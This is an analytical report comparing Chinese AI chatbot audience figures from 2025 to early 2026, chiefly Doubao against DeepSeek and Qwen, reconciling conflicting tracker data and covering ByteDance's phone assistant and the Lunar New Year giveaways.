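Almost 40% of the users who left DeepSeek in May switched to Doubao, according to QuestMobile data that Chow reported in September, which seems to explain the change at the top. An earlier QuestMobile report, covered by Tech Edition, found that 59% of the users who left DeepSeek in May had moved to Baidu's Ernie by June. The two groups almost certainly overlap, because if each person had moved to only one app, only about 1% would be left for Yuanbao, Kimi, every other AI product and everyone who stopped using chatbots.

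iResearch's data have the same feature. 李 examined people who had spent more than half of their AI days on one app in February and a smaller share in March. Of those who drifted away from DeepSeek, 46.6% used Doubao, 33.0% Yuanbao and 22.8% Kimi, and with the smaller apps the shares add up to almost 120%. In the opposite direction, 82.9% of those who drifted away from Doubao used DeepSeek. Those two percentages might suggest that Doubao was losing the exchange, yet they don't reveal how many people moved in each direction, and Doubao gained 15 million devices that month.

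QuestMobile's 40% is also less impressive given how popular Doubao was overall. The firm's half-year report for 2026 implies that AI-native apps had about 269 million monthly users in May 2025. Doubao had about 130 million that quarter, or 48% of that total. A former DeepSeek user was thus no more likely to be using Doubao than anyone else with an AI app. The 40% would be strong evidence of switching if QuestMobile counted only people who had not used Doubao before, but Chow's report does not say whether it did.

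The figure shows that many people who stopped using DeepSeek then used another chatbot, often Doubao. Working out how much of Doubao's growth came from users DeepSeek lost would also require knowing how many people left DeepSeek and how many already had both apps.

### The month Doubao regained first place

Sources give dates from March to August, largely because they measure different things.

| Source of the data | Measure | When Doubao was ahead of DeepSeek |
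|---|---|---|
| iResearch | Times people opened the app in China | Throughout January to March |
| AICPB | Monthly app users worldwide | By March |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Downloads | From April |
| QuestMobile | Downloads in China | Second quarter |
| QuestMobile | Monthly users in China | August |

Jiang reported that AICPB counted almost 100 million monthly users for Doubao in March and around 77 million for DeepSeek. Even on this count, Doubao trailed Quark, a search and cloud storage app that Alibaba had just turned into an AI assistant, which had nearly 150 million. AICPB's figure for DeepSeek is doubtful, because it covers the whole world but is lower than the 105.5 million devices that iResearch counted in China alone. The Decoder's *Quark* noted that the ranking relied on app store data and left out websites.

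The April date comes from *ByteDance's TikTok playbook is winning consumer AI*, a newspaper column in which Thorbecke (2025) wrote that Doubao had "led the charts every month" since overtaking DeepSeek. This most likely refers to downloads, because it directly follows download figures. DeepSeek fell behind in downloads months before it fell behind in use, which can happen when an app already has many users.

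Some reports confused downloads with monthly users. tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Chatbot Downloads Plunge as AI Apps for Work and Study Surge* (2025) said in its summary that Doubao had passed DeepSeek in both in the second quarter, but the article itself gave DeepSeek 170 million monthly users and Doubao 130 million.

For August, QuestMobile counted 157 million monthly users for Doubao, up 6.6% from July, and 143 million for DeepSeek, down 4%. Those growth rates put Doubao at about 147.3 million in July and DeepSeek at about 149.0 million, so DeepSeek was very likely still narrowly ahead that month. Because the published figures are rounded, Doubao's true July figure could have been as high as 147.8 million and DeepSeek's as low as 147.7 million. Chow wrote that Doubao "remains" the most popular AI app, and KrASIA's *ByteDance’s Doubao widens lead over DeepSeek* also implied that it had led in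 July, although both reports gave the same growth rates. On QuestMobile's monthly count, Doubao therefore regained first place in August 2025, after about six months in second.

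## September to December 2025: the lead widens, and why

DeepSeek's decline paused in September 2025, but Doubao still pulled further ahead. QuestMobile counted 172 million monthly users for Doubao, 15 million more than in August, and 145 million for DeepSeek, a gain of 2 million. Doubao's lead nearly doubled in a month, from 14 million to 27 million.

Parameter reported QuestMobile's finding that nearly 60% of AI-native apps lost users in the third quarter, although the audience for AI apps of all kinds grew from 680 million in June to 729 million in September. The 60% figure counts all apps equally, whether they have a few thousand users or as many as DeepSeek.

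Few apps had a large audience. On 5 November, Ant Group announced that its health assistant AQ had become the fifth AI-native app with more than 10 million monthly users, according to GMT8 Press' *Domestic AI native applications with "tens of millions of monthly active users* (2025). The other four were Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Jimeng, ByteDance's image and video generator. Kimi, which had 22 million users a year earlier by QuestMobile's count, was no longer in this group.

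Doubao's lead over DeepSeek kept widening. In November, Doubao's monthly users rose 5.3% to 167.9 million while DeepSeek's fell 3.7%, according to AICPB figures reported in Particle.news' *Alibaba’s Qwen Tops Global AI App Growth in November*. In QuestMobile's weekly ranking for early December, Doubao had almost twice as many users as DeepSeek, though weekly counts favour apps that people open often.

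### Pictures, videos and shopping

On 9 September ByteDance released Seedream 4.0, an image model, in Doubao and Jimeng. The company had previously used separate models to create pictures from text and to edit them. Seedream 4.0 does both, so a user can upload a photo and type what should change. ByteDance's *Seedream 4.0 Officially Released* (2025) demonstrated this with a portrait whose background, clothes and artistic style changed while the woman's face stayed the same. The model can also combine up to a dozen pictures, for example to show someone wearing clothes from several photos, and it can draw the same character repeatedly for a comic or a set of stickers. It was more than ten times faster than its predecessor and could finish an image in a few seconds.

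Many of these uses produce something to post. One of ByteDance's sample prompts turns a picture into a realistic figurine on a desk. Such images were spreading on social media at the time, made with an image editor nicknamed Nano Banana that Google had released in late August. China blocks Google, so Doubao was a much easier way for people there to make them. Anyone who saw one on Douyin could make their own in Doubao for free.

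ByteDance said that Seedream 4.0 beat Google's Nano Banana on MagicBench, ByteDance's own test. The Star's *ByteDance unveils new AI image model to rival Google DeepMind’s ‘Nano Banana’* (2025) noted that the company had not published the results in a technical report and that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had not yet evaluated the model. The comparison probably mattered little to Doubao's users, most of whom could not easily use Nano Banana.

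Image generation may have drawn people to Doubao. Its monthly audience grew by 6.6% in August and by about 9.6% in September, when ByteDance released its image model Seedream 4.0. The start of the school year in September may also have contributed, since students use chatbots for homework. ByteDance has not published how many users made pictures or used Seedance, its video model, to make videos.

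Doubao's links to Douyin's shops cannot explain September's growth, because they came later. iTiger's *ByteDance Accelerates AI Shopping Integration Amid Industry Pressure* dated the first to October, when Doubao could recommend goods from Douyin's mall during a conversation and send the user there to buy them. The first categories included cosmetics, home goods and products for mothers and children. In November ByteDance added product cards, which iTiger described as completing the path from a question to "one-click shopping". That overstates the change, because by iTiger's own timeline, media tests did not find that users could pay without leaving Doubao until March 2026. The shopping links look more like a way to earn money from existing users than to attract new ones.

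### A phone that Doubao could operate

On 1 December ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a prototype phone with a Doubao assistant built into its operating system. It cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and sold out immediately, though the companies made only a limited number. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reported that ZTE was selling it only to developers and people in the industry.

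ByteDance had a strong reason to want Doubao built into phones. In September, the assistants of China's six largest phone makers had 535 million users, nearly twice as many as all AI-native apps together, according to QuestMobile figures reported by Caixin. But most phone makers would not give ByteDance the deep access it needed, partly because they were building their own assistants. ZTE had less to lose from granting that access because its market share was small.

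The assistant operated other companies' apps by reading the screen and simulating taps. A user stated a goal aloud, and the assistant repeated these steps until the task was finished. In ByteDance's demonstration, it compared a product's price in several shops and booked a restaurant. It could use the shopping apps Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, the review and lifestyle apps Dianping and Xiaohongshu, and the travel app Trip.com, as well as ByteDance's own Douyin and Feishu.

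This method relied on a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software simulate a user's touches and which phone manufacturers normally reserve for their own system components. Because the method required no technical connection from the owners of those apps, ByteDance could offer a service that worked across rival platforms without first negotiating with them.

The rivals reacted within days. When users tried to run WeChat through the assistant, WeChat logged them out with a message about an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers to turn the assistant off before continuing. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reported that several Alibaba apps, including Taobao and the ticket seller Damai, were refusing logins from the phone. WeChat denied acting deliberately and suggested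 that the assistant had triggered its ordinary security controls.

ByteDance quickly backed down. It stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, then restricted its use for finance, games and collecting the rewards that some apps give active users, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025).

There were real security reasons to object. Sacks (2026) reports in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that banks could not tell the assistant's taps from a customer's, which made fraud harder to detect. ByteDance answered that the assistant acted only with the user's explicit consent, would not make payments, and did not store screen content in the cloud or train models on it. But Sacks describes a viral video in which a user's bank balance appeared on other devices logged into the same Doubao account. If the video was genuine, some screen content must have left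 the phone.

The app owners also had money at stake. A shopping app earns money from advertisements and recommendations that people see while they browse, but someone who sends an assistant to find the lowest price sees few of them. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told a forum in Beijing that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Tencent had protected WeChat in a similar way in 2020, when it blocked links from Feishu and from Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk, citing privacy.

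ByteDance tried again in September 2026 with a consumer version of the assistant on a new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) reported that ByteDance offered phone control only as a beta feature and introduced a protocol that lets developers limit it. Developers can allow or refuse automation for a whole app, a single page or a particular action.

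By mid-October, the owners of 151 apps had refused to let the Doubao assistant operate them, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*. Of these apps, 65 were affiliated with Tencent, 23 with Alibaba, 14 with the video company Kuaishou and 11 with the delivery company Meituan. The list gives no reasons, but it includes the chatbots DeepSeek, Kimi, Yuanbao and Qwen, whose refusals can hardly be explained by bank fraud. ByteDance said it would respect every refusal but would gradually extend automation to other third-party apps, so the assistant may still end up operating the apps of developers who do nothing. In *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, Hsiao (2026) wrote that the answer to whether apps would let an assistant in was "mostly not yet".

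The phone had almost no effect on Doubao's user figures for 2025. ByteDance and ZTE made few units, and QuestMobile's December ranking covers the beginning of the month, when the phone had only just gone on sale. The phone mainly showed how much ByteDance depended on its rivals for Doubao to do more than answer questions.

### Qwen, Afu and Lingguang

Alibaba already owned many of the services that ByteDance's phone tried to reach from outside. It opened a public beta of the Qwen app on 17 November 2025 and said it planned to add maps, food delivery, travel booking and shopping (Alibaba, 2025). At launch, the app could hold voice calls, help with programming, and produce a research report with slides from a single instruction.

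Alibaba updated its existing apps and relaunched them under the single name Qwen, according to The Star's *Alibaba’s main AI app debuts strongly in effort to rival ChatGPT* (2025). AICPB estimated that Qwen's monthly audience rose by 149% in November to 18.3 million, which implies that it already had about 7.4 million users in October. The relaunch therefore added about 11 million that month.

The app had more than 10 million downloads in its first week and entered the top three of Apple's free-app chart in China. Estimates of its audience over the following weeks differ widely.

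| Source of the count | What it covers | Qwen users (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| AICPB | Monthly users of the app, November | 18.3 |
| Alibaba | Monthly users of the app, website and PC program, 23 days after launch | More than 30 |
| Xsignal | Monthly users, within 30 days of launch | 40 |
| Xsignal | Weekly users, within 30 days of launch | 19 |

Alibaba's figure is higher than AICPB's partly because it is for a later date and partly because it includes people who used Qwen on a computer, as Awisee's *Qwen App* pointed out. Xsignal's weekly count of 19 million, published in KrASIA's *Alibaba's Qwen app hits 40 million users* (2025), is harder to reconcile with QuestMobile's ranking for early December. QuestMobile ranked Qwen fifth, behind Yuanbao, which had 20.8 million weekly users, and Ant's health assistant, which was fourth. Qwen could have had 19 million only if the health assistant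 had even more weekly users, though it had just passed 10 million monthly users in November. More likely, Qwen grew quickly during December or Xsignal counted users more generously.

Ant had renamed the health assistant Afu by late December. It grew much faster than the average AI app in its first months, as new apps often do when a large company promotes them, but it competes with Doubao only on health questions. Ant's other new app, Lingguang, is a general assistant and so a more direct rival. Users downloaded it more than a million times in four days after its November release, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba’s Qwen App Debuts Strongly in Effort to Rival ChatGPT*. GMT8 Press' *In the domestic market, AI large models "dig powder* (2025) reported that it entered QuestMobile's top ten the following month.

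None of these apps threatened Doubao's lead before the end of the year. Even Xsignal's count of 40 million monthly users for Qwen was less than a quarter of AICPB's count for Doubao. But Alibaba had shown that it could add users faster than any other challenger since DeepSeek.

### What explains the lead

Sacra attributed Doubao's success to Douyin, which had about 880 million monthly users in January 2025. It argued that ByteDance did not need to persuade people to form a new habit, because it put Doubao into an app they already opened all day. Sacra also treated Doubao's 157 million users as the audience of a social media feature, but that number is QuestMobile's August count for the standalone app, which excludes use of the AI features inside Douyin. Links in Douyin raised Doubao's ranking only if people then installed and opened the Doubao app.

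Douyin's help was valuable but not decisive. Doubao had it in February 2025 and still lost first place to DeepSeek, which had no such outlet. Ownership by ByteDance did not guarantee an audience on Doubao's scale either. Jimeng, another ByteDance app, ranked below Yuanbao, which had about 33 million monthly users in September, so Doubao's audience was at least five times as large as Jimeng's. However, Jimeng is a more specialised product, and ByteDance may have promoted it less.

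Li Bangzhu of AICPB put more weight on the product, telling Chow that ByteDance starts from users' practical problems. The video calls and the photo editor fit this description, since both let people do something useful without technical knowledge. How often people opened the app is also consistent with his view, because promotion can get people to install an app but is less likely to keep them coming back.

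Jimeng is also a problem for this explanation. It offered the same Seedream model as Doubao but remained much smaller, so a good image generator was not enough by itself. Doubao may have had an advantage because it put image generation in the same free app as search, voice calls and homework help, which gave people who came for one feature reasons to return for others. Li attributed the app's appeal to solving practical problems, but China Innovation Watch described an audience built through entertainment, and said Qwen's users came more for work, search and shopping. Entertainment is the better description of figurine pictures, though Doubao's 172 million users surely used the app for both.

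Advertising is the weakest explanation for Doubao's widening lead. China Innovation Watch reported in April 2025 that Doubao was advertising aggressively, but so were Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Quark. Even after Tencent's huge campaign, Yuanbao had less than a fifth of Doubao's audience in September. Moonshot had also spent heavily on advertising Kimi in 2024, and Kimi's audience then shrank.

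ByteDance insiders claimed that Doubao had needed little marketing. According to TechNode, they said the company had spent less on marketing and user acquisition for Doubao than for any of its other products that had reached 100 million daily users. They gave no amount, and those other products may have been expensive to promote, so ByteDance could still have spent far more on Doubao than most apps cost to market.

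Doubao also had an advantage over some of the products in that comparison. ByteDance had already built the audiences of Toutiao and Douyin when it launched Doubao, so it could show the app to hundreds of millions of people without buying advertisements from other companies. TechNode's report mentions this "organic traffic" from Douyin and Toutiao alongside the claim of low spending. If the claim is true, it is better evidence that Douyin was important than that Doubao's features attracted users on their own.

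Promotion on Douyin also cost ByteDance revenue, because it could not sell the ad space it used for Doubao to other advertisers. That lost revenue may not appear in Doubao's marketing budget, and nobody outside the company knows how large it was. At the 30 yuan that Moonshot reportedly paid for each registration on Bilibili, acquiring 172 million users would have cost about 5.2 billion yuan, not far below AppGrowing's estimate of nearly 6 billion for Yuanbao. The true figure was probably lower, since many people must have found Doubao through friends or the news, but it could easily have been larger than the marketing spending the insiders had in mind.

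A marketing budget also leaves out computing costs. ByteDance pays for every answer and picture that Doubao gives a free user, and generating images and video, which helped make the app attractive, takes far more computing than a short text reply. Low marketing costs therefore do not mean that Doubao's users were cheap to win or keep.

The evidence suggests that both Douyin and the product itself helped widen Doubao's lead. Douyin gave ByteDance a cheap and steady supply of people willing to try Doubao, and the range of free features is the best available explanation for why so many of them stayed. It is unclear which mattered more, because ByteDance has not published how many new users came through Douyin or how long they kept using the app.

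## February 2026: the user figures when Doubao 2.0 launched

ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 on Saturday, 14 February 2026, the day before the Lunar New Year holiday began. The release included three general-purpose models of different sizes, Pro, Lite and Mini, and a programming model, Code. ByteDance put Pro and Code into the Doubao app and sold developers access to all four through Volcano Engine, according to its *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). It designed the models to work as agents, which complete tasks in many steps, such as finding information, summarising it and drawing conclusions. The company claimed Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about a tenth of the price, but admitted its models trailed the world's best on some difficult tests.

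Reuters suggested that ByteDance wanted to get ahead of a new DeepSeek model after R1 caught it off guard a year earlier. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) noted that DeepSeek did not release one over the holiday.

Reuters described the release as "an upgrade of the country's most widely used artificial-intelligence app", treating the model and the app as one product. The user figures in the launch coverage all cover dates before the release, so they don't show how people received the new model. In its launch statement, ByteDance gave no user count for the app and wrote only that its models supported consumer products with "hundreds of millions of users".

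### A ranking from December

The 155 million weekly users in the launch coverage come from QuestMobile's ranking for 8 to 14 December 2025, two months before the release.

| App | Owner | WAU (millions) | Doubao's WAU as a multiple of the app's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 155 | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 81.56 | 1.9 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 20.84 | 7.4 |
| Afu (formerly AQ) | Ant Group | 10.25 | 15.1 |
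| Qwen | Alibaba | 8.72 | 17.8 |
| Doubao Aixue | ByteDance | 7.22 | 21.5 |

Doubao had 155 million weekly users, 1.9 times as many as DeepSeek and more than the other five apps' combined count of 128.6 million. Doubao Aixue is a separate study app, so its users are not part of the 155 million.

The ranking was badly out of date by launch day. Alibaba had begun giving away coupons to spend through the Qwen app on 6 February. Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), an article about a Morgan Stanley report based on QuestMobile data, put Qwen's weekly users at 165 million for 9 to 15 February, the week Doubao 2.0 came out. That was 19 times Qwen's December count and twice DeepSeek's December count, so DeepSeek was very probably no longer second. Doubao had averaged 179 million weekly users since the start of the year. If it matched that average in launch week,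 it led Qwen by only 14 million.

Reuters mentioned the coupons and the jump in Qwen's daily users later in the same article. But a reader who remembered only the ranking would have misidentified the runner-up and greatly overestimated Doubao's lead.

### Where the 100 million daily users came from

The claim that Doubao had more than 100 million daily users originated in a report published by the Chinese technology site 36Kr on 24 December 2025. TechNode, summarising the report in English, attributed the number to people familiar with ByteDance's internal data. These people had access to better evidence than any outside tracker, but they were anonymous. They also praised Doubao's low marketing costs in the same report, so they probably wanted the app to look good.

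The report does not specify what the figure measures. Doubao could have passed 100 million users on a single busy day or averaged that many over weeks. The figure could cover only the phone app, or also the website and desktop program.

Two months later, AICPB published a similar number, but for the day of the Lunar New Year gala. The journalists Pan and Goh reported on 25 February that, by AICPB's count, Doubao had passed 100 million daily users on 16 February, when state television broadcast the gala with ByteDance as a partner. AICPB added that this was about four times the level of early February. That implies an ordinary audience of about 25 million, which contradicts the claim for the weeks before the gala.

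Press coverage at the launch could only have relied on the December leak, because the gala had not yet taken place. Later coverage used the holiday count instead. In April, Fortune's only evidence that Doubao's position would last was a daily count from the holiday, when the televised gala had inflated the audience.

A news report on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model from the same week, carried by LexisNexis, put Doubao's user base at "approaching 200 million" without specifying whether this meant daily, weekly or monthly users. The figure is higher than any available count for an ordinary day, so it may be weekly or monthly. QuestMobile's weekly average of 179 million would be consistent with it.

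### Checking the daily counts against the weekly one

QuestMobile's counts of Doubao's daily users in early February are well below 100 million but more than three times AICPB's figure of 25 million for the same days. Reuters reported that Qwen reached 58 million daily users at the start of its giveaway, 23 million fewer than Doubao had that day, which puts Doubao at about 81 million. Wallstreetcn gave about 84 million for 10 February.

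The weekly count makes it possible to test these numbers. Everyone who belongs to an app's weekly audience opened it on at least one day and at most seven. If they opened it on *d* days on average, the seven daily counts add up to WAU × *d*, and therefore

average DAU ÷ WAU = *d* ÷ 7.

The ratio can range from one-seventh (14.3%), if everyone came on only one day of the week, to 100%, if everyone came every day.

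| Source of the daily count | DAU (millions) | Share of 155 million WAU | Days of use per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance insiders, December 2025 | 100 | 65% | 4.5 |
| QuestMobile, 10 February 2026 | 84 | 54% | 3.8 |
| AICPB, early February 2026 | 25 | 16% | 1.1 |

The ratios of 65% and 54% are both plausible for an app that people use out of habit. A student who uses Doubao only on school days uses it five days a week, and an office worker who uses it every other day uses it three or four. The 65% is on the high side for a whole audience, which always includes people who open an app once and forget about it.

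A ratio of 16% is hard to believe because it would mean that at least 87% of Doubao's weekly users opened it on only one day that week. People trying a new app might do that, but Doubao had been China's largest chatbot app for most of the previous 20 months.

A weakness of this test is that it divides February's daily counts by a weekly count from December. QuestMobile's weekly average of 179 million for early 2026 is closer in time. Wallstreetcn described it only as the average for the year to date, but it seems to describe January. The article gives Qwen's average for the same period as 17 million, which must exclude the weeks of the giveaways, because Qwen had at least 127 million weekly users in each of the three weeks from 2 February.

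QuestMobile's 84 million daily users are 47% of the 179 million weekly users, which means the average weekly user used Doubao on 3.3 days a week. AICPB's 25 million daily users are 14.0% of the weekly total, just under the minimum of 14.3%, which is the share if every weekly user used the app on only one day. This does not prove AICPB wrong, because "about four times" is rounded and a single day can be quieter than the average. But AICPB's daily count and QuestMobile's weekly count cannot both be close to the truth unless almost no one used Doubao on more than one day a week.

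QuestMobile's data on less popular chatbots support the same conclusion. Baidu's Ernie, by then a minor app, averaged 627,000 daily and 2.2 million weekly users in early 2026, a ratio of 29%. Yuanbao's 7 million daily users in January were 34% of its weekly audience in December. Qwen had about 7 million daily users before its giveaway, or 41% of its weekly average. It would be strange if people returned to Doubao, the market leader, less than half as often as they returned to Ernie.

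Earlier usage gives AICPB's daily figure some support, though. AICPB estimated Doubao's monthly audience at 167.9 million in November, close to QuestMobile's level, and 25 million daily users would be 15% of that. The average monthly user would then have opened Doubao on four or five days a month, about as often as in November 2024, when Jinshi Data reported close to 9 million daily users. QuestMobile's 84 million daily users would be 47% of a monthly audience of 179 million, the smallest possible if the weekly average is right. The average user would then have opened Doubao on up to 14 days a month, which could mean that people's frequency of use almost tripled in little more than a year.

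Such a large change is plausible because ByteDance had added video calls, a reasoning mode and photo editing in the meantime. The insiders' figure of 100 million is also much closer to QuestMobile's count than to AICPB's. QuestMobile's 81 to 84 million is the best available estimate of Doubao's audience on an ordinary day in early February.

### Why the daily counts might differ

The insiders' figure of 100 million is 16 to 19 million higher than QuestMobile's 81 to 84 million. Use on computers can't explain much of this gap, although a count of phone apps would miss it and ByteDance did announce a total in 2024 that combined phones and computers. Doubao's website received 112.1 million visits in January, according to ToolsWithAI's *China AI Products Web Traffic TOP 20* (2026), so it averaged at most 3.6 million visitors a day. The computer program can't have added much either, because QuestMobile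 counted only 18 million monthly users for all AI programs on personal computers in May 2026.

The rest of the gap has several possible explanations. ByteDance may have counted people who talk to Doubao without opening its app. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026) describes users messaging it inside Douyin as if it were another person. Use for homework may have fallen in early February, when schools were on holiday, although QuestMobile's weekly count had risen since December. The 100 million figure may also be from a record day.

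Company figures may also be generally higher than QuestMobile's. Tencent said that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily users over the holiday, at least 23% more than QuestMobile's highest count of 40.5 million. The insiders' number for Doubao is 19% to 23% above QuestMobile's counts for early February. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they make it more plausible that ByteDance's insiders and QuestMobile were both roughly right and were measuring different things.

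No such adjustment makes QuestMobile's and AICPB's figures agree. If QuestMobile counts devices and AICPB counts people, the average Doubao user would need more than three phones to explain the gap. AICPB's counts could be too low because its sample misses some kinds of user, but then its counts for similar apps should also be too low, and they are not.

| App | QuestMobile, DAU before the giveaways (millions) | AICPB, DAU in early February (millions) |
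|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 81–84 | About 25 |
| Yuanbao | 7 | 20 |
| Qwen | 7 | Under 10 |

AICPB's count is less than a third of QuestMobile's for Doubao but almost three times QuestMobile's for Yuanbao. The Yuanbao counts differ partly because QuestMobile's is for January, before Tencent began handing out cash through the app on 1 February. Doubao had about 12 times as many daily users as Yuanbao according to QuestMobile, but only a quarter more according to AICPB.

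The two firms' estimates were closer on the day of the gala, when QuestMobile counted 144.5 million daily users for Doubao and AICPB counted more than 100 million. Doubao's audience grew by 72% from 10 February in QuestMobile's data and fourfold from early February in AICPB's. If one firm had always missed the same share of users, both would have found the same growth. AICPB may have adjusted its holiday numbers to match company announcements, since its peak for Yuanbao is the same round 50 million that Tencent published, but this is a guess.

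Reports also disagree about how many daily users Qwen had before the giveaway. Wallstreetcn gave about 17 million and Reuters gave 7 million, although both cited QuestMobile. The 17 million figure matches Qwen's weekly average in the Wallstreetcn article, and daily and weekly users could only be equal if every user opened the app every day. Someone probably mistook the weekly figure for a daily one and then used it to calculate how many users the giveaway had gained.

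### Alibaba's 100 million monthly users

On 15 January Alibaba (2026) announced that the Qwen app had passed 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. A month earlier QuestMobile had counted 8.72 million weekly users. The gap is too wide for the two figures to measure the same thing, even allowing for the different dates, the difference between weekly and monthly counts, and Qwen's rapid growth.

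Qwen's app averaged about 17 million weekly users in early 2026, according to QuestMobile. Even if nobody used it in more than one week, that would amount to about 73 million different people in 30 days. Qwen's website had 34.9 million visits in January. If each visit came from a different person who did not have the app, the combined total would be 108 million. The app and website together could have passed 100 million monthly users only if almost no one came back to either.

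Either QuestMobile missed a large share of Qwen's users or Alibaba counted more than the app and its website. KrASIA reported that Xsignal counted 19 million weekly users, more than twice QuestMobile's figure for an overlapping period, so QuestMobile's may be too low. But Xsignal's monthly estimate was 40 million, and the app probably did not more than double that in the four weeks before Alibaba's announcement, so Alibaba may also have counted users elsewhere.

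Alibaba's wording elsewhere suggests that it defines Qwen's users broadly. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on 14 January that Qwen had passed 100 million monthly users "on the consumer (C-end) side" and noted that it was also available on the web and on PCs. Alibaba Cloud later claimed that "consumer-facing Qwen" had more than 300 million monthly users "across all platforms" in February. Alibaba did not list the platforms, but they may include Qwen functions inside its other apps, which QuestMobile would count as in-app AI features.

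The difference matters because some comparisons use Alibaba's own number for Qwen and an outside estimate for Doubao. The Asia Society, an American non-profit that publishes research on China, wrote in early 2026 that Doubao had about 163 million monthly users and Qwen more than 100 million, and concluded that Alibaba was "catching up fast". Qwen's audience was more than 60% the size of Doubao's on those numbers, but less than 10% on QuestMobile's weekly averages for the same weeks (17 million for Qwen and 179 million for Doubao).

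The estimate for Doubao also looks out of date, because it puts Doubao's monthly audience below QuestMobile's weekly average of 179 million. In January, Alibaba was much further behind than the comparison suggests, though it was catching up a few weeks later, once it started paying people to use Qwen.

### DeepSeek's lead on the web

DeepSeek's chatbot website had far more visits than Doubao's in both January and February, according to ToolsWithAI, a site that ranks AI products. The last column of the table shows each site's February visits multiplied by the share that came from China.

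| Website | Visits, January (millions) | Visits, February (millions) | Share from China, February | Visits from China, February (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 298.3 | 273.2 | 39.1% | 106.9 |
| Doubao | 112.1 | 97.5 | 92.6% | 90.3 |
| Kimi | 33.5 | 44.9 | 52.5% | 23.6 |
| Qwen | 34.9 | 31.6 | 91.8% | 29.0 |
| Yuanbao | 19.4 | 15.2 | 94.6% | 14.4 |

DeepSeek's website had 2.8 times as many visits as Doubao's worldwide in February but only 18% more from China, and it may not have led in China in January. a16z (Andreessen Horowitz) cited data from the analytics company Similarweb that put China's share of DeepSeek's web traffic at 33.5% in January, which would be about 100 million visits. Doubao would have had about 104 million visits from China that month if its Chinese share was the same as in February. The two sites were roughly level in China, and which one led depends on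 the month and on which estimate of DeepSeek's foreign traffic is right.

ToolsWithAI blamed the holiday for a fall in visits to most chatbots. DeepSeek's visits fell by 8.4%, but February is three days shorter than January, and DeepSeek's daily visits rose slightly, from 9.6 million to 9.8 million. Doubao's daily visits fell from 3.6 million to 3.5 million. People who use a chatbot at work were presumably on holiday, while Doubao's phone app was gaining users.

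The site called web traffic "the most honest vote" that developers, geeks and power users cast on AI models. Traffic may reflect those groups' preferences well, since they work at computers, but it is a poor guide to the general public in China, who mostly use Doubao on their phones. In February, Doubao's site received about 3.2 million visits a day from China, while the app had more than 80 million daily users.

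Web use was also too small to change which company had the larger Chinese audience. DeepSeek's 106.9 million visits from China come to about 27 million a week. Even if each visit came from a different person who never opened the app, DeepSeek's December audience would rise only from 82 million to 108 million weekly users, short of the 155 million who used Doubao's app alone.

### Claims about the lead that hold up

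Every outside firm that compared chatbot apps in China ranked Doubao first. QuestMobile ranked it first by weekly users in December and by daily users in early February. AICPB also ranked it first by daily users, though its count for Doubao was much lower. MoonFox, another Chinese data company, ranked it first over the holiday, according to Nikkei Asia. The firms disagree on most other figures, which makes their agreement on first place more convincing.

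The sources differ on which app was second. DeepSeek was second in QuestMobile's weekly ranking for December. Yuanbao was second among the three apps AICPB compared in early February, and MoonFox placed it close behind Doubao over the holiday. Qwen was 23 million daily users behind Doubao in QuestMobile's data for 6 February. The size of the lead also changed quickly. In one week of December, Doubao had "nearly twice DeepSeek's total", as KrASIA put it. On 6 February it had 1.4 times as many daily users as Qwen, but in the week that began with the gala it had about twice as many weekly users, 253 million to Qwen's 127 million.

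The claim that Doubao had more than 100 million daily users should include a date, because the evidence differs by day. Both trackers support it for 16 February, but the only evidence for an ordinary day is what ByteDance insiders told 36Kr.

Doubao's first place also depends on counting only app use. Alibaba Cloud reported 300 million monthly users for Qwen in February, more than the 253 million QuestMobile counted for Doubao in its best week, but Alibaba's figure covers a month rather than a week and includes more than an app. Doubao trailed in downloads on launch day, 14 February, when it ranked third among free iPhone apps in China, behind Afu and Qwen, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026).

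## February and March 2026: the Lunar New Year giveaways

The Lunar New Year is China's longest holiday, and in 2026 it lasted nine days from 15 February, longer than in most years. Hundreds of millions of people travel home, and technology companies have long used the occasion to win new users, according to Graphic Online's *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026). The best-known case is from 2015, when Tencent let people send red envelopes, the traditional holiday gifts of cash, through WeChat. This helped WeChat Pay gain ground on Alipay, which then dominated mobile payments in China.

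In 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu tried something similar with their chatbots. George Chen, a technology analyst at the Asia Group in Hong Kong, told NPR that history was repeating itself. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a chatbot doesn't give better answers when a user's friends install it too. A payment service becomes more useful as more friends and shops join it, so people who came for a gift in 2015 had a reason to stay.

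### What the companies offered

The last column of the table gives estimates by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which reviewed the campaigns in a report that Wallstreetcn summarised on 3 March.

| Company and app | Dates | Main offer | Estimated cost (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen | From 6 February, with coupons valid until 3 March | Coupons worth 25 yuan for orders placed through the app | More than 5 |
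| ByteDance, Doubao | 13 to 16 February | Cash prizes of up to 8,888 yuan, 100,000 robots, drones and other devices, and a part in the state television gala | Far more than 1.5 |
| Tencent, Yuanbao | 1 to 23 February | Cash | 1 |
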